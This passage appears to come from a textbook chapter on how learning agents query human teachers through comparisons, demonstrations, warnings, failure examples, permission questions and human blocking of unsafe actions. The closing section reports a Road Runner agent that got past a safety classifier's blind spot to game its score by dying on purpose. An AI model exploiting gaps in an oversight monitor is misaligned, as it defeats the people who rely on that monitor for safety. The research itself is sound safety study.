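To choose between asking for a comparison and asking for a demonstration, the learner needs to measure both on the same scale. One way is to treat every answer as a choice. A comparison is a choice between two clips, and a demonstration is a choice among all the ways the teacher could have performed the task. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses this idea to cover many kinds of human feedback with a single model.

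The formula for two options extends to any number of options. The probability of each option is the exponential of its reward, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. Suppose the user can take hold of the robot's arm and demonstrate a reach at 2, 3.5, 5, 6.5 or 8 metres per second. A user whose ideal is 2 will demonstrate that speed 78% of the time and 3.5 metres per second 17% of the time. Averaged over both kinds of user, the demonstration provides 0.89 bits of information, compared with 0.72 bits from the better comparison. But if a demonstration takes 40 seconds and a comparison takes five, the comparison provides more than six times as much information per second.

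The calculation also assumes that people demonstrate as well as they judge. If the user handles the arm clumsily, so that differences in reward affect the demonstration only half as strongly, the demonstration's value falls to 0.51 bits. The comparison is then better even when time is ignored. A learner that uses the same reliability setting for every kind of answer will overrate the kind its teacher is bad at.

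*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) turned this approach into an algorithm for robots. Earlier systems had optimised the query within one type of interaction, such as demonstrations, preferences or corrections. INQUIRE estimates the information gain across several types and selects both the type and the query. Fitzgerald and colleagues report that it performed robustly across tasks compared with existing methods. Designers can also set a penalty for each type, so demonstrations could carry a higher penalty in a busy kitchen than in a laboratory.

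### What teachers say when they can say anything

If teachers can say whatever they like, they don't necessarily choose the most informative kind of answer. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied 104 pairs of people playing a game. One player steered a robot around a screen and collected coloured shapes without knowing what they were worth. The other knew the values and sent chat messages after each of ten rounds, with no limit on time or wording. A program then sorted the messages into three forms:

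- Evaluations, such as "Not a good move", appeared in 63% of rounds.
- Descriptions, such as "I think Yellow is bad", appeared in 34%.
- Statements of what the player should have done, such as "Top left would have been better", appeared in 6%. Sumers and colleagues call these imperative, and they match what earlier sections called corrections.

Some rounds contained more than one form. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to evaluations as the other player improved. When players did badly in the sixth round, descriptions became more common again. Corrections were probably rare because each round of the game offered 124 possible combinations of objects, and it was easier to say "pink is good" than to spell out the best combination.

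Sumers and colleagues then trained artificial learners on one form of message at a time. On new levels, their best-performing design scored 58% of the maximum after training on descriptions, 50% after evaluations and 32% after corrections. The gaps partly reflect how well that design could interpret each form. From corrections, for example, it could only identify which corner of the screen the teacher meant. But descriptions led to higher scores than evaluations even though teachers gave descriptions about half as often.

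A feature query such as "Does yellow matter?" invites a description such as "Yellow is bad". In a game like this one, where teachers already supply plenty of evaluations, the learner would do better to ask about features.

### Recommending an action or judging one

A teacher who watches the learner step by step can recommend the next action or grade the last one. A recommendation can carry more information. If there are eight possible actions, naming the best one conveys three bits, while "right" or "wrong" conveys at most one. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) asked whether people are also better at recommending actions than at grading them.

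Bignold and colleagues used Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. Ten people pressed a key to recommend accelerating left or right, and ten others pressed a key to approve or disapprove of the car's last action. None of the twenty had experience of machine learning. The researchers explained the best strategy to everybody beforehand and gave them half a second per step to respond, which participants could adjust. Both groups had two keys, so a recommendation could carry no more information than an approval or disapproval.

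The people who recommended actions were almost twice as accurate as those who judged them. They also gave input on more than twice as many steps, and on nearly twice the share of steps where they had the chance. Bignold and colleagues prefer the share as a measure of engagement, because a car that learns quickly finishes in fewer steps and leaves less time for advice. But the evidence for a difference in share is weak (p = 0.11). They counted it as significant by setting their threshold at 0.1146, exactly the p-value of the weakest difference they accepted. The differences in accuracy and number of steps remain significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

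The accuracy gap may be largely due to timing. A recommendation to go left is probably still right if it arrives one step late, because the best direction rarely changes between neighbouring positions. But a late judgement is applied to a different action from the one the teacher meant, and an untrained car picks its actions almost at random. In support of this explanation, Bignold and colleagues found that recommendations were least accurate around the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, while errors in the judgements had no obvious pattern.

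This makes the result less relevant to a learner that pauses and asks. If the car stops and waits for a verdict on its last action, it can't apply that verdict to the wrong action. But recommendations seem safer for a learner that keeps moving while the teacher comments. The recommending group also felt that the car followed their input better, but that difference is the weakest, at 0.1146.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

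Developers often train language models on preference comparisons. A judge, either a person or another language model, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), developers adjust the model so that preferred answers become more likely relative to rejected ones. Others first use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly the judge would rate an answer.

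Comparisons from human experts are expensive, so researchers have tried to work out which pairs are worth judging. Many borrowed from the *dueling bandit* problem, in which a learner compares options two at a time to find the best one or reduce its own uncertainty. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods against choosing pairs at random. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 language models, estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, and picked a pair for an AI judge to compare. They then used the resulting comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

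The table shows improvement over the starting model. The first column is the average across four benchmarks after DPO, and the second is the result on a separate benchmark for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise.

| Method of choosing the pair | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
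| The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that both seem likely to be best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One answer that seems best and one that seems worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| The largest gap in quality that is still plausible | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's answer and a small model's, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The older methods did worse than random choice after DPO because they often paired two strong answers, which left the model little to learn from the contrast. The two methods that looked for a wide gap between answers did better with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random choice did with 60,000. More than half of the best-and-worst method's advantage over random choice comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, but the method was also ahead on the other three.

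The method in the last row assumes that the large model's answer is better than the small one's. It produced the highest score after DPO without any queries, which complicates the case for asking. However, it produced a poor reward model, and its results dropped sharply when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two other training methods.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the opposite intuition, that near-ties are the most informative pairs because they are the most ambiguous. The two positions can be reconciled by separating pairs that are near-ties for the teacher from pairs that are near-ties only in the learner's estimate. If the teacher has almost no preference, as between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, the answer is mostly noise. But a learner that doesn't know whether its teacher likes short or thorough answers may rate one of each equally,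 while the teacher finds the choice easy. The best pairs to ask about also depend on the goal, since a reward model has to rank close answers correctly, whereas DPO seems to benefit from a clear example of good and bad.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit from active selection. The study trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters, each of which generated its own candidate answers during training. The selection method first picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in estimated reward. Compared with choosing pairs at random, this did not consistently increase how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, whether the judge was weak or from the GPT-5 family.

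This method also looked for large gaps, so preferring easy pairs can't be enough by itself. The source of the answers may explain the difference. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's. Answers from a single model are likely to be closer in quality, so there is less to gain from choosing pairs carefully. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, and another might have done better on the same answers.

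Active selection also made each round of querying and training take about 20 times as long. That is hard to justify when an AI judge can label extra pairs cheaply. The extra computing time could be worth it if the judge is a doctor who charges by the hour, provided that active selection reduced the number of questions. Both experiments used AI judges, which don't get bored or annoyed, so the results don't account for one of the main reasons for asking people easy questions.

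Oh and colleagues did find one clear benefit of active selection in Gemma-2B, the model most prone to collapse. When they trained it to be harmless using random pairs, its scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of about 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the judges, because some training runs went badly wrong. With active selection, the scores barely changed. The effect was far smaller in the other models, so active selection may be worth using when a model is prone to collapse, even if it doesn't reduce the number of questions.

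## Asking for warnings as well as recommendations

Most of the queries described so far ask for the right action or the better of two behaviours. A learner can also ask what to avoid. This second query is worthwhile only if the learner couldn't have worked out the answer from the recommendation and the answer changes what the learner does.

### What each answer is worth at the chasm

Suppose the agent at the chasm knows that one of its four actions is best and another is fatal, but not which ones. If the teacher names the best action, the agent gains log₂ 4 = 2 bits about which action is best. It also learns that this action isn't fatal, which leaves three candidates for the fatal action instead of four and provides only log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits about which one it is. If the teacher names the fatal action instead, the agent gains 2 bits about the fatal action and 0.415 bits about the best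 one.

There are 12 ways to pick a best action and a different fatal one, so the agent starts with log₂ 12 = 3.585 bits of uncertainty. Whichever question it asks first, the answer removes 2 bits, and the answer to the other question removes the remaining 1.585. The two questions are therefore equally informative, but this measure doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

In this example, the rewards are the same as before (+10 for jumping, −100 for falling, −1 for a wasted step). The agent explores on 20% of its visits and otherwise breaks ties at random.

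| What the teacher has said | Chance of a fall per visit | Average reward per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% at first | −23 at first |
| "Jump." | 5% | 3.4 |
| "Don't walk forward." | 0%, if exploration respects the warning | 2.7 at first, 8.5 once the agent knows that jumping works |
| Both | 0%, if exploration respects the warning | 8.5 |

The recommendation is the better answer for a single visit, but it leaves a 5% chance of a fall on each visit, or an 87% chance of at least one fall in forty. An agent without a teacher would eventually reach the same 3.4 by falling until it learned to jump. The warned agent usually discovers that jumping works by its third visit, and then does as well as an agent that got both answers. For an agent that already has the recommendation, the warning adds about 5.1 per visit, which makes up for a query penalty of 2 on the first visit.

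All of that 5.1 comes from exploration. The warning adds nothing if the agent consults it only when choosing deliberately, because an agent that knows it should jump would never choose to walk forward.

An agent that obeys warnings during exploration risks never discovering that one is mistaken. If the teacher mistakenly recommends standing still, the agent tries it and gets −1, which is some evidence that the teacher was wrong. But an agent mistakenly warned against jumping never jumps, so it gets no such evidence. Letting warnings expire after a while would allow the agent to test them, but that is a bad idea when the action really is fatal.

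The best question also depends on how many actions are dangerous. If only one of a bomb's ten wires is safe to cut, the learner should ask which one it is, because a warning about one deadly wire leaves eight others. If only one of ten mushrooms is poisonous, the learner needs just one warning to try the rest safely. Van Buiten and Keren (2009), in *Speakers' choice of frame in binary choice*, note that recommending one of two options is logically equivalent to recommending against the other, and that with more options it is more efficient to recommend the preferred one than to reject all the others. This holds for a learner that chooses only once, but one that will keep experimenting may get more from a warning about the one option that would kill it.

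### Five people explain Mario

In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) tested warnings on an agent that learned to play a version of the video game Mario Bros. Mario runs to the right, collects coins and avoids enemies. He loses if he falls into a chasm, runs out of time or suffers repeated injuries. Krening and colleagues use "advice" to mean only recommendations.

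Five people first played the game at three levels of difficulty so that they had all seen the same objects. They then explained it three times, always in the same order:

- In free speech, they explained the game to someone who supposedly knew nothing about it.
- In the prompted format, the experimenter asked for one recommended action per object and suggested a sentence to complete: "When Mario encounters an object, he should do this action."
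- In a survey, they saw pictures of the objects and a list of actions, and chose one action for each object they thought important.

| Format | Usable answers | People who gave advice about chasms | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | 19 sentences | 0 of 5 | Collect, jump over, do not run into and others |
| Prompted sentence | 27 sentences | 3 of 5 | Almost always "jump" |
| Survey | Every entry | 5 of 5 | Varied again |

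Chasms were the leading cause of death in the game, yet nobody mentioned them in free speech, perhaps because people left out whatever seemed obvious. Krening and colleagues noticed that almost nobody explained how to deal with steps, and a person who plays video games may also think that avoiding holes is too obvious to mention. But with only five people, the result is compatible with a population in which as many as 45% would mention chasms unprompted.

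Everyone in the survey gave advice about chasms because chasms were on the list. A learner that can recognise objects without knowing whether they are dangerous can do the same by asking about each object it has seen. But it can't ask about a hazard it has never encountered. It may also get answers from people who don't know, since every participant gave advice about every object on the list, including objects they hadn't met while playing.

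The prompt produced more usable sentences but worse advice. If Mario jumps straight up whenever he meets something, he eventually loses the level. Krening and colleagues blame the mental effort of remembering the objects while fitting each answer into a set form. The survey removed most of that effort by supplying the objects and actions. Their explanation is plausible, but some participants may have been abbreviating, since a person who says "jump" about a chasm presumably means "jump across it". Participants also always gave the prompted explanation second, when they may have felt they had already explained the game.

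The prompt also seems to have discouraged warnings. Only 4 of the 44 sentences people gave in response to it were true warnings. In free speech, the filter described below marked about half the sentences as negative, and 47% of those were true warnings, which suggests warnings made up roughly a quarter of the total. None of the three formats included a question about what Mario should avoid.

### Turning a warning into behaviour

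The Mario system had to classify each sentence of an explanation as a recommendation or a warning before it could use the explanation. Krening and colleagues used *sentiment analysis*, which sorts text into positive and negative. Their software was trained on film reviews, so it tended to treat any mention of danger as negative. It classified "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" as a warning, although the speaker was recommending a jump. In the prompted explanations, 84% of the sentences it marked as negative were recommendations.

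They fixed many of these errors by splitting each negative sentence into clauses and counting the sentence as a recommendation if at least half of its clauses were positive or neutral. This raised overall accuracy from 56% to 83% in free speech and from 50% to 86% in the prompted explanations. The remaining errors matter because they reverse the teacher's meaning. If the system takes "Do not walk right into an enemy" as a recommendation, Mario starts out walking into every enemy.

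An agent can't always use a warning that describes an outcome instead of an action. For example, an agent playing Mario can't directly follow "Do not fall into chasms" because falling isn't one of the game's controls. It needs a warning about an action, or enough experience to know which actions lead to a fall.

The agent learned by a form of Q-learning that keeps separate value estimates for each type of object. A recommendation to jump right for coins applies wherever the coin is. For instance, Mario might follow it the first 25 times he sees a coin to the northeast and the first 25 times he sees one to the southwest, while updating his estimates from the rewards he gets. By then the agent has learned where the advice works, so it drops the advice and relies on its estimates.

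To make the agent follow advice during the trial period, the system gives recommended actions an artificial value of +2000 and actions the teacher warns against −2000, both far beyond any reward in the game. Actions without advice start at 0. In an example from Krening and colleagues, a teacher recommends moving right for coins and jumping right for enemies, and warns against moving left for coins and walking right for enemies. Mario then meets a coin and an enemy together.

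| | Jump right | Walk right | Move left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, starting value | 0 | +2000 | −2000 |
| Enemy, starting value | +2000 | −2000 | 0 |
| **Starting total** | **+2000** | **0** | **−2000** |
| Coin, learned value | +10 | +10 | −1 |
| Enemy, learned value | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| **Learned total** | **+60** | **−40** | **−1** |

Jumping right ranks first both before and after learning, but the other two actions swap places. At first, the agent gives the warning about coins as much weight as the warning about enemies, so it ranks moving left last. With experience, it learns that the penalty is 1 for missing a coin and 50 for hitting an enemy.

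Equal weights can also lead to bad choices from the start. If there are three coins and one enemy, the recommendations to walk right add up to +6000 and the warning subtracts only 2000, leaving +4000. Jumping right still scores +2000, so Mario walks into the enemy. A learner could avoid this by asking how bad each outcome is, or by treating the worst outcomes as prohibitions, which no number of coins can outweigh.

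### Where the doubled reward came from

When Krening and colleagues added warnings to recommendations, the agent earned about twice as much reward. They suggest that an agent that queries a teacher may do better by asking for both. The result is encouraging but is weak evidence that warnings help.

The comparison they plot uses one participant's teaching and one type of object. Averaging the results over 100 trials evens out luck in the game but not differences between teachers. They also don't say where the warnings in the plot came from. The agents learned from the survey answers, but the survey asked only for actions to take.

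The plot is for coins, which can't hurt Mario. A higher coin reward might mean that he survived longer and collected more, or that a warning such as "don't move left" steered him towards coins. Krening and colleagues don't report whether warnings reduced deaths. They do report that, after 400 trials, Mario fell into 16% of chasms with the best participant's recommendation and without warnings, compared with 34% with no advice.

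Adding warnings also changed how the agent chose actions. Without them, it looked at each object separately and took the action with the single highest value. In the example, that rule would have made the agent walk right for the coin's +2000 and ignore the enemy's −2000. The researchers therefore had the agent add up the values across objects, as in the table.

Adding up the values can protect Mario without any warning. Suppose he is in the air and can't jump. With the learned values, the original rule gives walking right a score of +10 because of the coin and moving left a score of 0 because of the enemy, so he walks right, into the enemy. Adding up the values gives walking right −40 and moving left −1, so he moves left. To measure the effect of the warnings, the experiment also needed an agent that added up the values but received no warnings.

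The experiment also did not test the main benefit in the chasm calculation. The Mario agent ignored advice and warnings whenever it explored, which it did 80% of the time at the start and never less than 15% of the time, so it could still pick a fatal action at random even if its teacher had warned against it.

*Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) reports the same doubling, but it is a two-page account of the same experiment, with identical figures for chasms, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. In their summary, the researchers attribute the improvement to warnings and the combined values together. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), in which people taught an agent by voice, uses the same sorting method. This shows that a later system can tell warnings from recommendations, but not how much the warnings help.

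### What people offer and what they want to hear

A learner needs to ask for warnings because people don't always volunteer them when they matter. Van Buiten and Keren found that people who wanted to influence a choice between two options mostly recommended the one they preferred. They were more likely to argue against an option when both were unattractive. A teacher who sees one good path and one deadly one may therefore point out only the good one.

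In the first experiment, 135 students had to persuade a friend to buy one used car instead of another, some by recommending car A and others by recommending against car B. Each then chose between two reasons, that A was better to drive or that B was worse. Of those arguing against B, 55% still chose the positive reason. In a follow-up about two unjust traffic fines, both involving suspended prison sentences, only 23% of those arguing against an option chose the positive reason. People seem to find negative language more natural when the options are plainly bad. The students chose between persuasive sentences that the researchers had written, so the experiments don't show what people would say when teaching.

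Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, studied the person receiving the advice. They compared recommendations for an option, recommendations against an option, information about the options, suggestions about how to decide, and sympathy. According to Jarrett's (2010) summary, *How to give advice*, hundreds of students in the two studies read about decisions such as which job to apply for, and rated how satisfied they would be if a friend gave them various combinations of advice.

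The students welcomed every kind of advice, including advice against an option, but they most consistently preferred information. A second group imagined asking an expert about locating a shop, laying off staff or investing an inheritance. These students again preferred information most, but they also liked being told which option to choose, especially when investing.

Satisfaction isn't the same as a good decision, and a program has no feelings about advice. Still, the result suggests that a learner could ask for information instead of a recommendation or a warning. Someone told that the chasm is thirty metres deep can work out that walking forward is fatal and that climbing down is also a bad idea. A learner that can draw such conclusions might do better to ask "What happens if I walk forward?" than to ask for a verdict on each action. A beginner that doesn't know falling is harmful still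 needs the warning.

### Learning from failed demonstrations

A teacher can also show the learner what to avoid. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program watches someone perform a task and works out a reward function that would explain their behaviour. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a careful driver never hits anyone, so a recording of their driving may contain little to show how bad a collision would be.

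In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) used demonstrations of failure as well as success. They point out that failures can be easy to get, since people produce plenty of them while learning to drive, and someone with no expertise can stage a collision in a simulator.

A failed run can be hard to interpret because most of it may have been fine. Shiarlis and colleagues handle this by counting *features*, such as how often a robot bumps into someone or reaches its target. One part of the reward draws the learner's counts towards those in the successful runs. A second part pushes them away from the failed runs. For each feature, its weight is

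w = (learner's count − count in failed runs) / λ

where λ sets how much the failures matter. Suppose the failed runs average 0.9 collisions and the learner currently averages 0.3. With λ at 2, the weight is −0.3, so the learner loses reward for collisions. If the failed runs reached the target 80% of the time and the learner does so 90% of the time, the weight on reaching it is only +0.05. In the more stable version of the method, λ starts high, so the learner copies the successes first, and then shrinks to give the failures more influence.

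In one simulation, a robot had to reach a target and avoid a moving obstacle. The table compares a learner that saw both successes and failures with one that saw only successes.

| Successful runs | Failed runs | Performance on the intended task | Similarity to the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the target and avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle | Better | About the same |
| Reach the target and avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle and reach the target | Better | Higher, because reaching the target counts as similar |
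| Reach the target | Hit the obstacle | Better | Lower |

Learning from failures as well as successes reduced harmful behaviour when the successful runs hadn't already shown the robot how to avoid it, but it improved performance on the intended task in all three cases. The learned rewards suggest why. When the learner saw only successes, its reward function was flat around the obstacle. When it also saw failures, the reward dropped there, which gave the robot a reason to avoid the obstacle even when it started from a position it had never seen. In the first case, the learner that also saw failures kept its advantage when the researchers increased the number of starting positions for successful runs from 5 to 2,000 but kept the number for failures at 5.

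The researchers also recorded 47 runs in which an expert drove a real telepresence robot politely around people. For safety, they staged the 59 failures in a simulator, where the robot ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Learning from failures again improved performance on the intended task, but it made little difference to how much the robot's behaviour resembled the failures, because copying the polite runs already avoided most of the rudeness. The evaluation was indirect because Shiarlis and colleagues had no true reward function for politeness. They estimated one from each set of recordings and used the estimates to generate new demonstrations and score the results. They left testing the learned policy on a robot for future work.

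The method also needs a lot of help from its designers. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out that somebody must label each run as a success or failure, and that the reward must be a weighted sum of known features. If the designers leave out the distance between the robot and a person, the robot can't learn from its failures that it is standing too close. An earlier method by Grollman and Billard, which learned from people's failed attempts at a task, needed even more labelling, because someone had to sort the failures by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short.

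*On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) uses recorded failures to help agents that seldom receive rewards from their environment. A program called a *discriminator* measures how different the agent's behaviour is from the failures, and the agent earns reward for the difference. Wu and Cao report results competitive with existing methods. However, an agent can behave differently from the failures without making progress, for example by standing at the edge of a chasm forever instead of falling in.

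### Negative examples for language models

*Learning from Failures* (2025) uses inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the reward function behind a language model trained on preference comparisons. Here, a "failure" is a pair of answers that the reconstructed reward ranks wrongly or barely distinguishes. The method looks for these pairs and makes special use of them in training, whereas earlier methods usually treated all pairs alike. The paper claims that this gives a sharper and more stable reconstruction. Every pair still includes an answer that the judge preferred, so the method doesn't test whether a language model can learn from bad examples alone.

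Bad examples alone might not be enough, because ruling out one answer doesn't show the model which of the others is best. Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a teacher says that the most likely one is harmful. If training removes that answer and keeps the others in proportion, their probabilities become 50%, 33% and 17%. This works well if the 30% answer was good. But if that answer was mediocre and the 10% answer was the best, the model now gives the mediocre answer half the time and the best one only a sixth of the time.

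The example is simplified, since in real training an adjustment that makes one answer less likely can also change the others. But it suggests that negative examples are better suited to removing a bad habit from a model that already gives good answers than to teaching it something new. The warned agent at the chasm had an easier task because it had only three actions left to try, and the environment rewarded it as soon as it found the right one. A language model can produce an enormous number of answers, and if all its feedback is negative, nothing confirms that it has found a good one.

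### When a warning adds little

If the chasm is shallow and the penalty for walking into it is 2 instead of 100, the recommendation alone yields a reward of 8.3 per visit, and adding the warning raises this to 8.5. The agent then needs nine visits to make up for a query that subtracts 2 from its reward, compared with one visit in the original game.

The benefit of a warning also shrinks as the agent explores less. At the fatal chasm, an agent that explores on 1% of visits gains about 0.26 per visit from the warning, compared with 5.1 for one that explores on 20%. An agent that never explores and follows a correct recommendation in every state gains nothing from the warning.

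Few teachers can recommend an action for every state, however, so learners have to generalise from the recommendations they get. A learner told to jump at several chasms may also jump at a cliff with no far side. The warning "Don't go over an edge unless you can land on the other side" would cover both places, even though the best action is different in each.

For a warning to help, the learner must also be able to recognise the danger. The Mario agent's description of its situation didn't include Mario's speed or whether he was in the air. A jump from what looked like the same position could therefore clear a chasm or end in it, depending on his speed. This probably caused some of the falls that remained after good advice. A warning not to jump too slowly wouldn't have prevented them, because the agent couldn't tell how fast Mario was moving.

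## Learning what is forbidden

The Mario agent stored each warning as a large negative number, so enough coins could outweigh it. A larger penalty sometimes makes an agent follow a rule, but in one experiment described below, agents kept breaking a rule even though the penalty exceeded anything they could earn.

### Why a penalty is not a prohibition

Suppose a delivery robot must not cross a flower bed, and its designers subtract 50 from its reward each time it does. If a delivery on the far side adds 60 and the only way there is across the bed, the robot will cross, because a net reward of 10 is more than the 0 it gets for staying put. It will also take a shortcut beside the bed that adds 5 to its reward but has a 5% chance of ending in the flowers, because the expected penalty is only 2.5.

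To turn the rule into a constraint, the designers keep a separate account of violations. A cost function c charges 1 for each forbidden step and 0 for every other step. The learner then has to solve this problem:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

The first sum is the learner's total reward and the second is its total cost. E is the average over many runs, γ discounts later steps as before, and d is the limit on cost. If d = 0, the robot must never cross the bed, because costs can't be negative and so the average can be zero only if the chance of a violation is zero. The robot therefore turns down the prize of 60, and would do the same if the prize were 6,000.

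A limit above zero allows the robot to cross occasionally. Suppose each run contains one delivery, d is 0.1, and discounting doesn't matter. The robot may then cross in up to 10% of runs, and its best policy is to cross at random with that probability, which earns 6 on average.

A penalty can't reliably produce that policy. With a penalty of 59 the robot always crosses, with 61 it never does, and with exactly 60 it has no preference. If another delivery has a reward of 200, the ration still allows crossing 10% of the time, but the penalty that leaves the robot indifferent is now 200. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves general versions of both points. In some constrained problems, every best policy chooses some actions at random, whereas an agent that only maximises reward always has a best policy that doesn't.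 A single penalty used in two tasks also can't always reproduce the behaviour that a single constraint produces in both.

These proofs matter less when d = 0. In a small, fully known world, a large enough penalty keeps the robot off the flowers just as the constraint does. But the robot still has to learn about the penalty, and it may do so by trampling the flowers. Many constrained methods have the same problem. They adjust a penalty during training, raising it when the average cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below d. The learner can therefore break the rule many times before it settles on a policy that follows it.

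### Asking for permission

People also leave out constraints when they give instructions. Someone who asks a robot to clean the house may not think to mention that an open door lets the cat escape. The robot could ask about everything it might disturb, but few people would put up with so many questions.

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh) sorts the features of the robot's surroundings into three groups. The robot may change free features, must not change locked ones, and doesn't know whether it may change the rest. The robot treats an unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise.

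In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch across an office. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet. The next two each require moving a box and opening a door, and the slowest goes round all the boxes but still requires opening the door. The robot first works out its best route if everything is allowed, then if the carpet is off limits, and so on. None of these routes involves a third box or another door, so the robot never needs to ask about them because no answer could change what it does. The boxes on the middle routes are worth asking about only if the user allows the robot to open the door.

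The robot may get only one chance to interrupt a person with a question. Suppose it has a slow route that it knows is safe, crossing the carpet would save ten minutes, and moving a box would save six. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that crossing it is forbidden but moving the box is allowed, which loses six minutes. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that moving it is forbidden but crossing the carpet is allowed, which loses ten. Zhang and colleagues choose the question with the smallest worst-case loss, a rule called *minimax regret*, so the robot asks about the carpet.

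The rule needs no estimate of what the user will say, which can also be a weakness. If the user is 1% likely to allow the carpet and 90% likely to allow the box, asking about the carpet saves six seconds on average, while asking about the box saves more than five minutes.

Sometimes the robot starts without a route it knows to be safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) try to find a safe route, or prove that none exists, with the fewest questions. Their smallest example has four features, which could be a door, a rug, a box and a plant. Both routes to the switch open the door, but one also dirties the rug and the other moves the box. The plant is on neither route, so the robot never asks about it.

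Suppose the door is free with probability 0.5, and the rug and the box with probability 0.6 each. A robot that asks about the door first can stop if the answer is no, because both routes need the door to be free. If the answer is yes, it asks about the rug, and about the box only if the rug is locked. On average that takes 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions.

The robot could instead ask about the rug first, because the rug is more likely to be free. If the user says it is free, the robot asks about the door. If not, it asks about the box, and then about the door only if the box is free.

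| Chance that each feature is free | Average questions, door first | Average questions, rug first |
|---|---|---|
| Door 50%, rug 60%, box 60% | 1.7 | 2.24 |
| Door 90%, rug 10%, box 10% | 2.71 | 2.09 |

The order is reversed in the second row because the job is probably impossible. Permission to open the door is then likely but not much use, while refusals about both the rug and the box would show that the job can't be done. The robot should start with whichever question is likely to end the conversation soonest, even if the answer that ends it is no.

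Finding the exact best order of questions becomes slow as the number of features grows. In simulated rooms with 14 carpets, it took about 41 seconds per question. Zhang and colleagues found two faster rules that needed close to the fewest possible questions. One scores each feature by how much an answer about it would help find a safe route and how much it would help prove that none exists.

No people took part in either set of experiments. The simulated user understood every question and always answered correctly, and permission for one carpet gave no information about permission for the next. The robot also had a complete model of its surroundings. A robot can't ask about anything missing from its model, so one whose model omits a cat could ask whether it may open the door, but not how that would affect the cat.

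Real permissions often come with conditions, such as "You can open the door if you close it behind you," and the 2018 paper considers this case too. Closing the door takes the robot only one extra step, so it gains little from asking whether the door may stay open and does better to ask about the carpet instead.

### Blocking the action

A person who can't list the forbidden actions in advance may still recognise one as it is about to happen. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested the intervention method described earlier on agents learning three Atari games, slowed down so that a person could keep up. Two of the researchers acted as overseers. They replaced each forbidden action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After four and a half hours, a classifier trained on their decisions took over the blocking for the rest of training.

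For comparison, other agents went through the same supervised phase and then received only the penalty, with nobody to block them.

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Violations with the classifier | Violations with the penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None | Continued at a low rate |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | None | Continued |
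| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | About 1 per 10,000 frames | Continued |

Agents with no supervision committed more than 10,000 violations in each game, so the penalty did help. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best score the agents ever reached, so no reward could make up for a violation. Because the learning method capped every reward and penalty at 1 in Space Invaders, the penalty there could not be that large.

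Saunders and colleagues traced the failure in Pong to forgetting. The agent's policy was a neural network, which kept changing as it learned from new games. Once the agent had learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, it had few new examples of what happened there, and it gradually became less likely to avoid the zone, until it tried to enter again. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move ranged from one in a billion to three in ten.

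They checked whether randomness in the agent's choices could be responsible instead. With learning on, the blocked agent attempted about 0.012 violations per episode when it chose partly at random and 0.079 when it always took its top choice. With learning off, the figures fell to 0.003 and zero. Removing the randomness did not reduce attempted violations while the agent was still learning, which suggests that the learning itself was responsible.

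Blocking avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the agent remembers. The Pong classifier even stopped an agent that Saunders and colleagues had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

The classifier can fail too, and in Road Runner the agent had an incentive to exploit its mistakes. By dying at the right moment, the agent could replay the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The classifier failed to block this, presumably because its training data had no similar scenes. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

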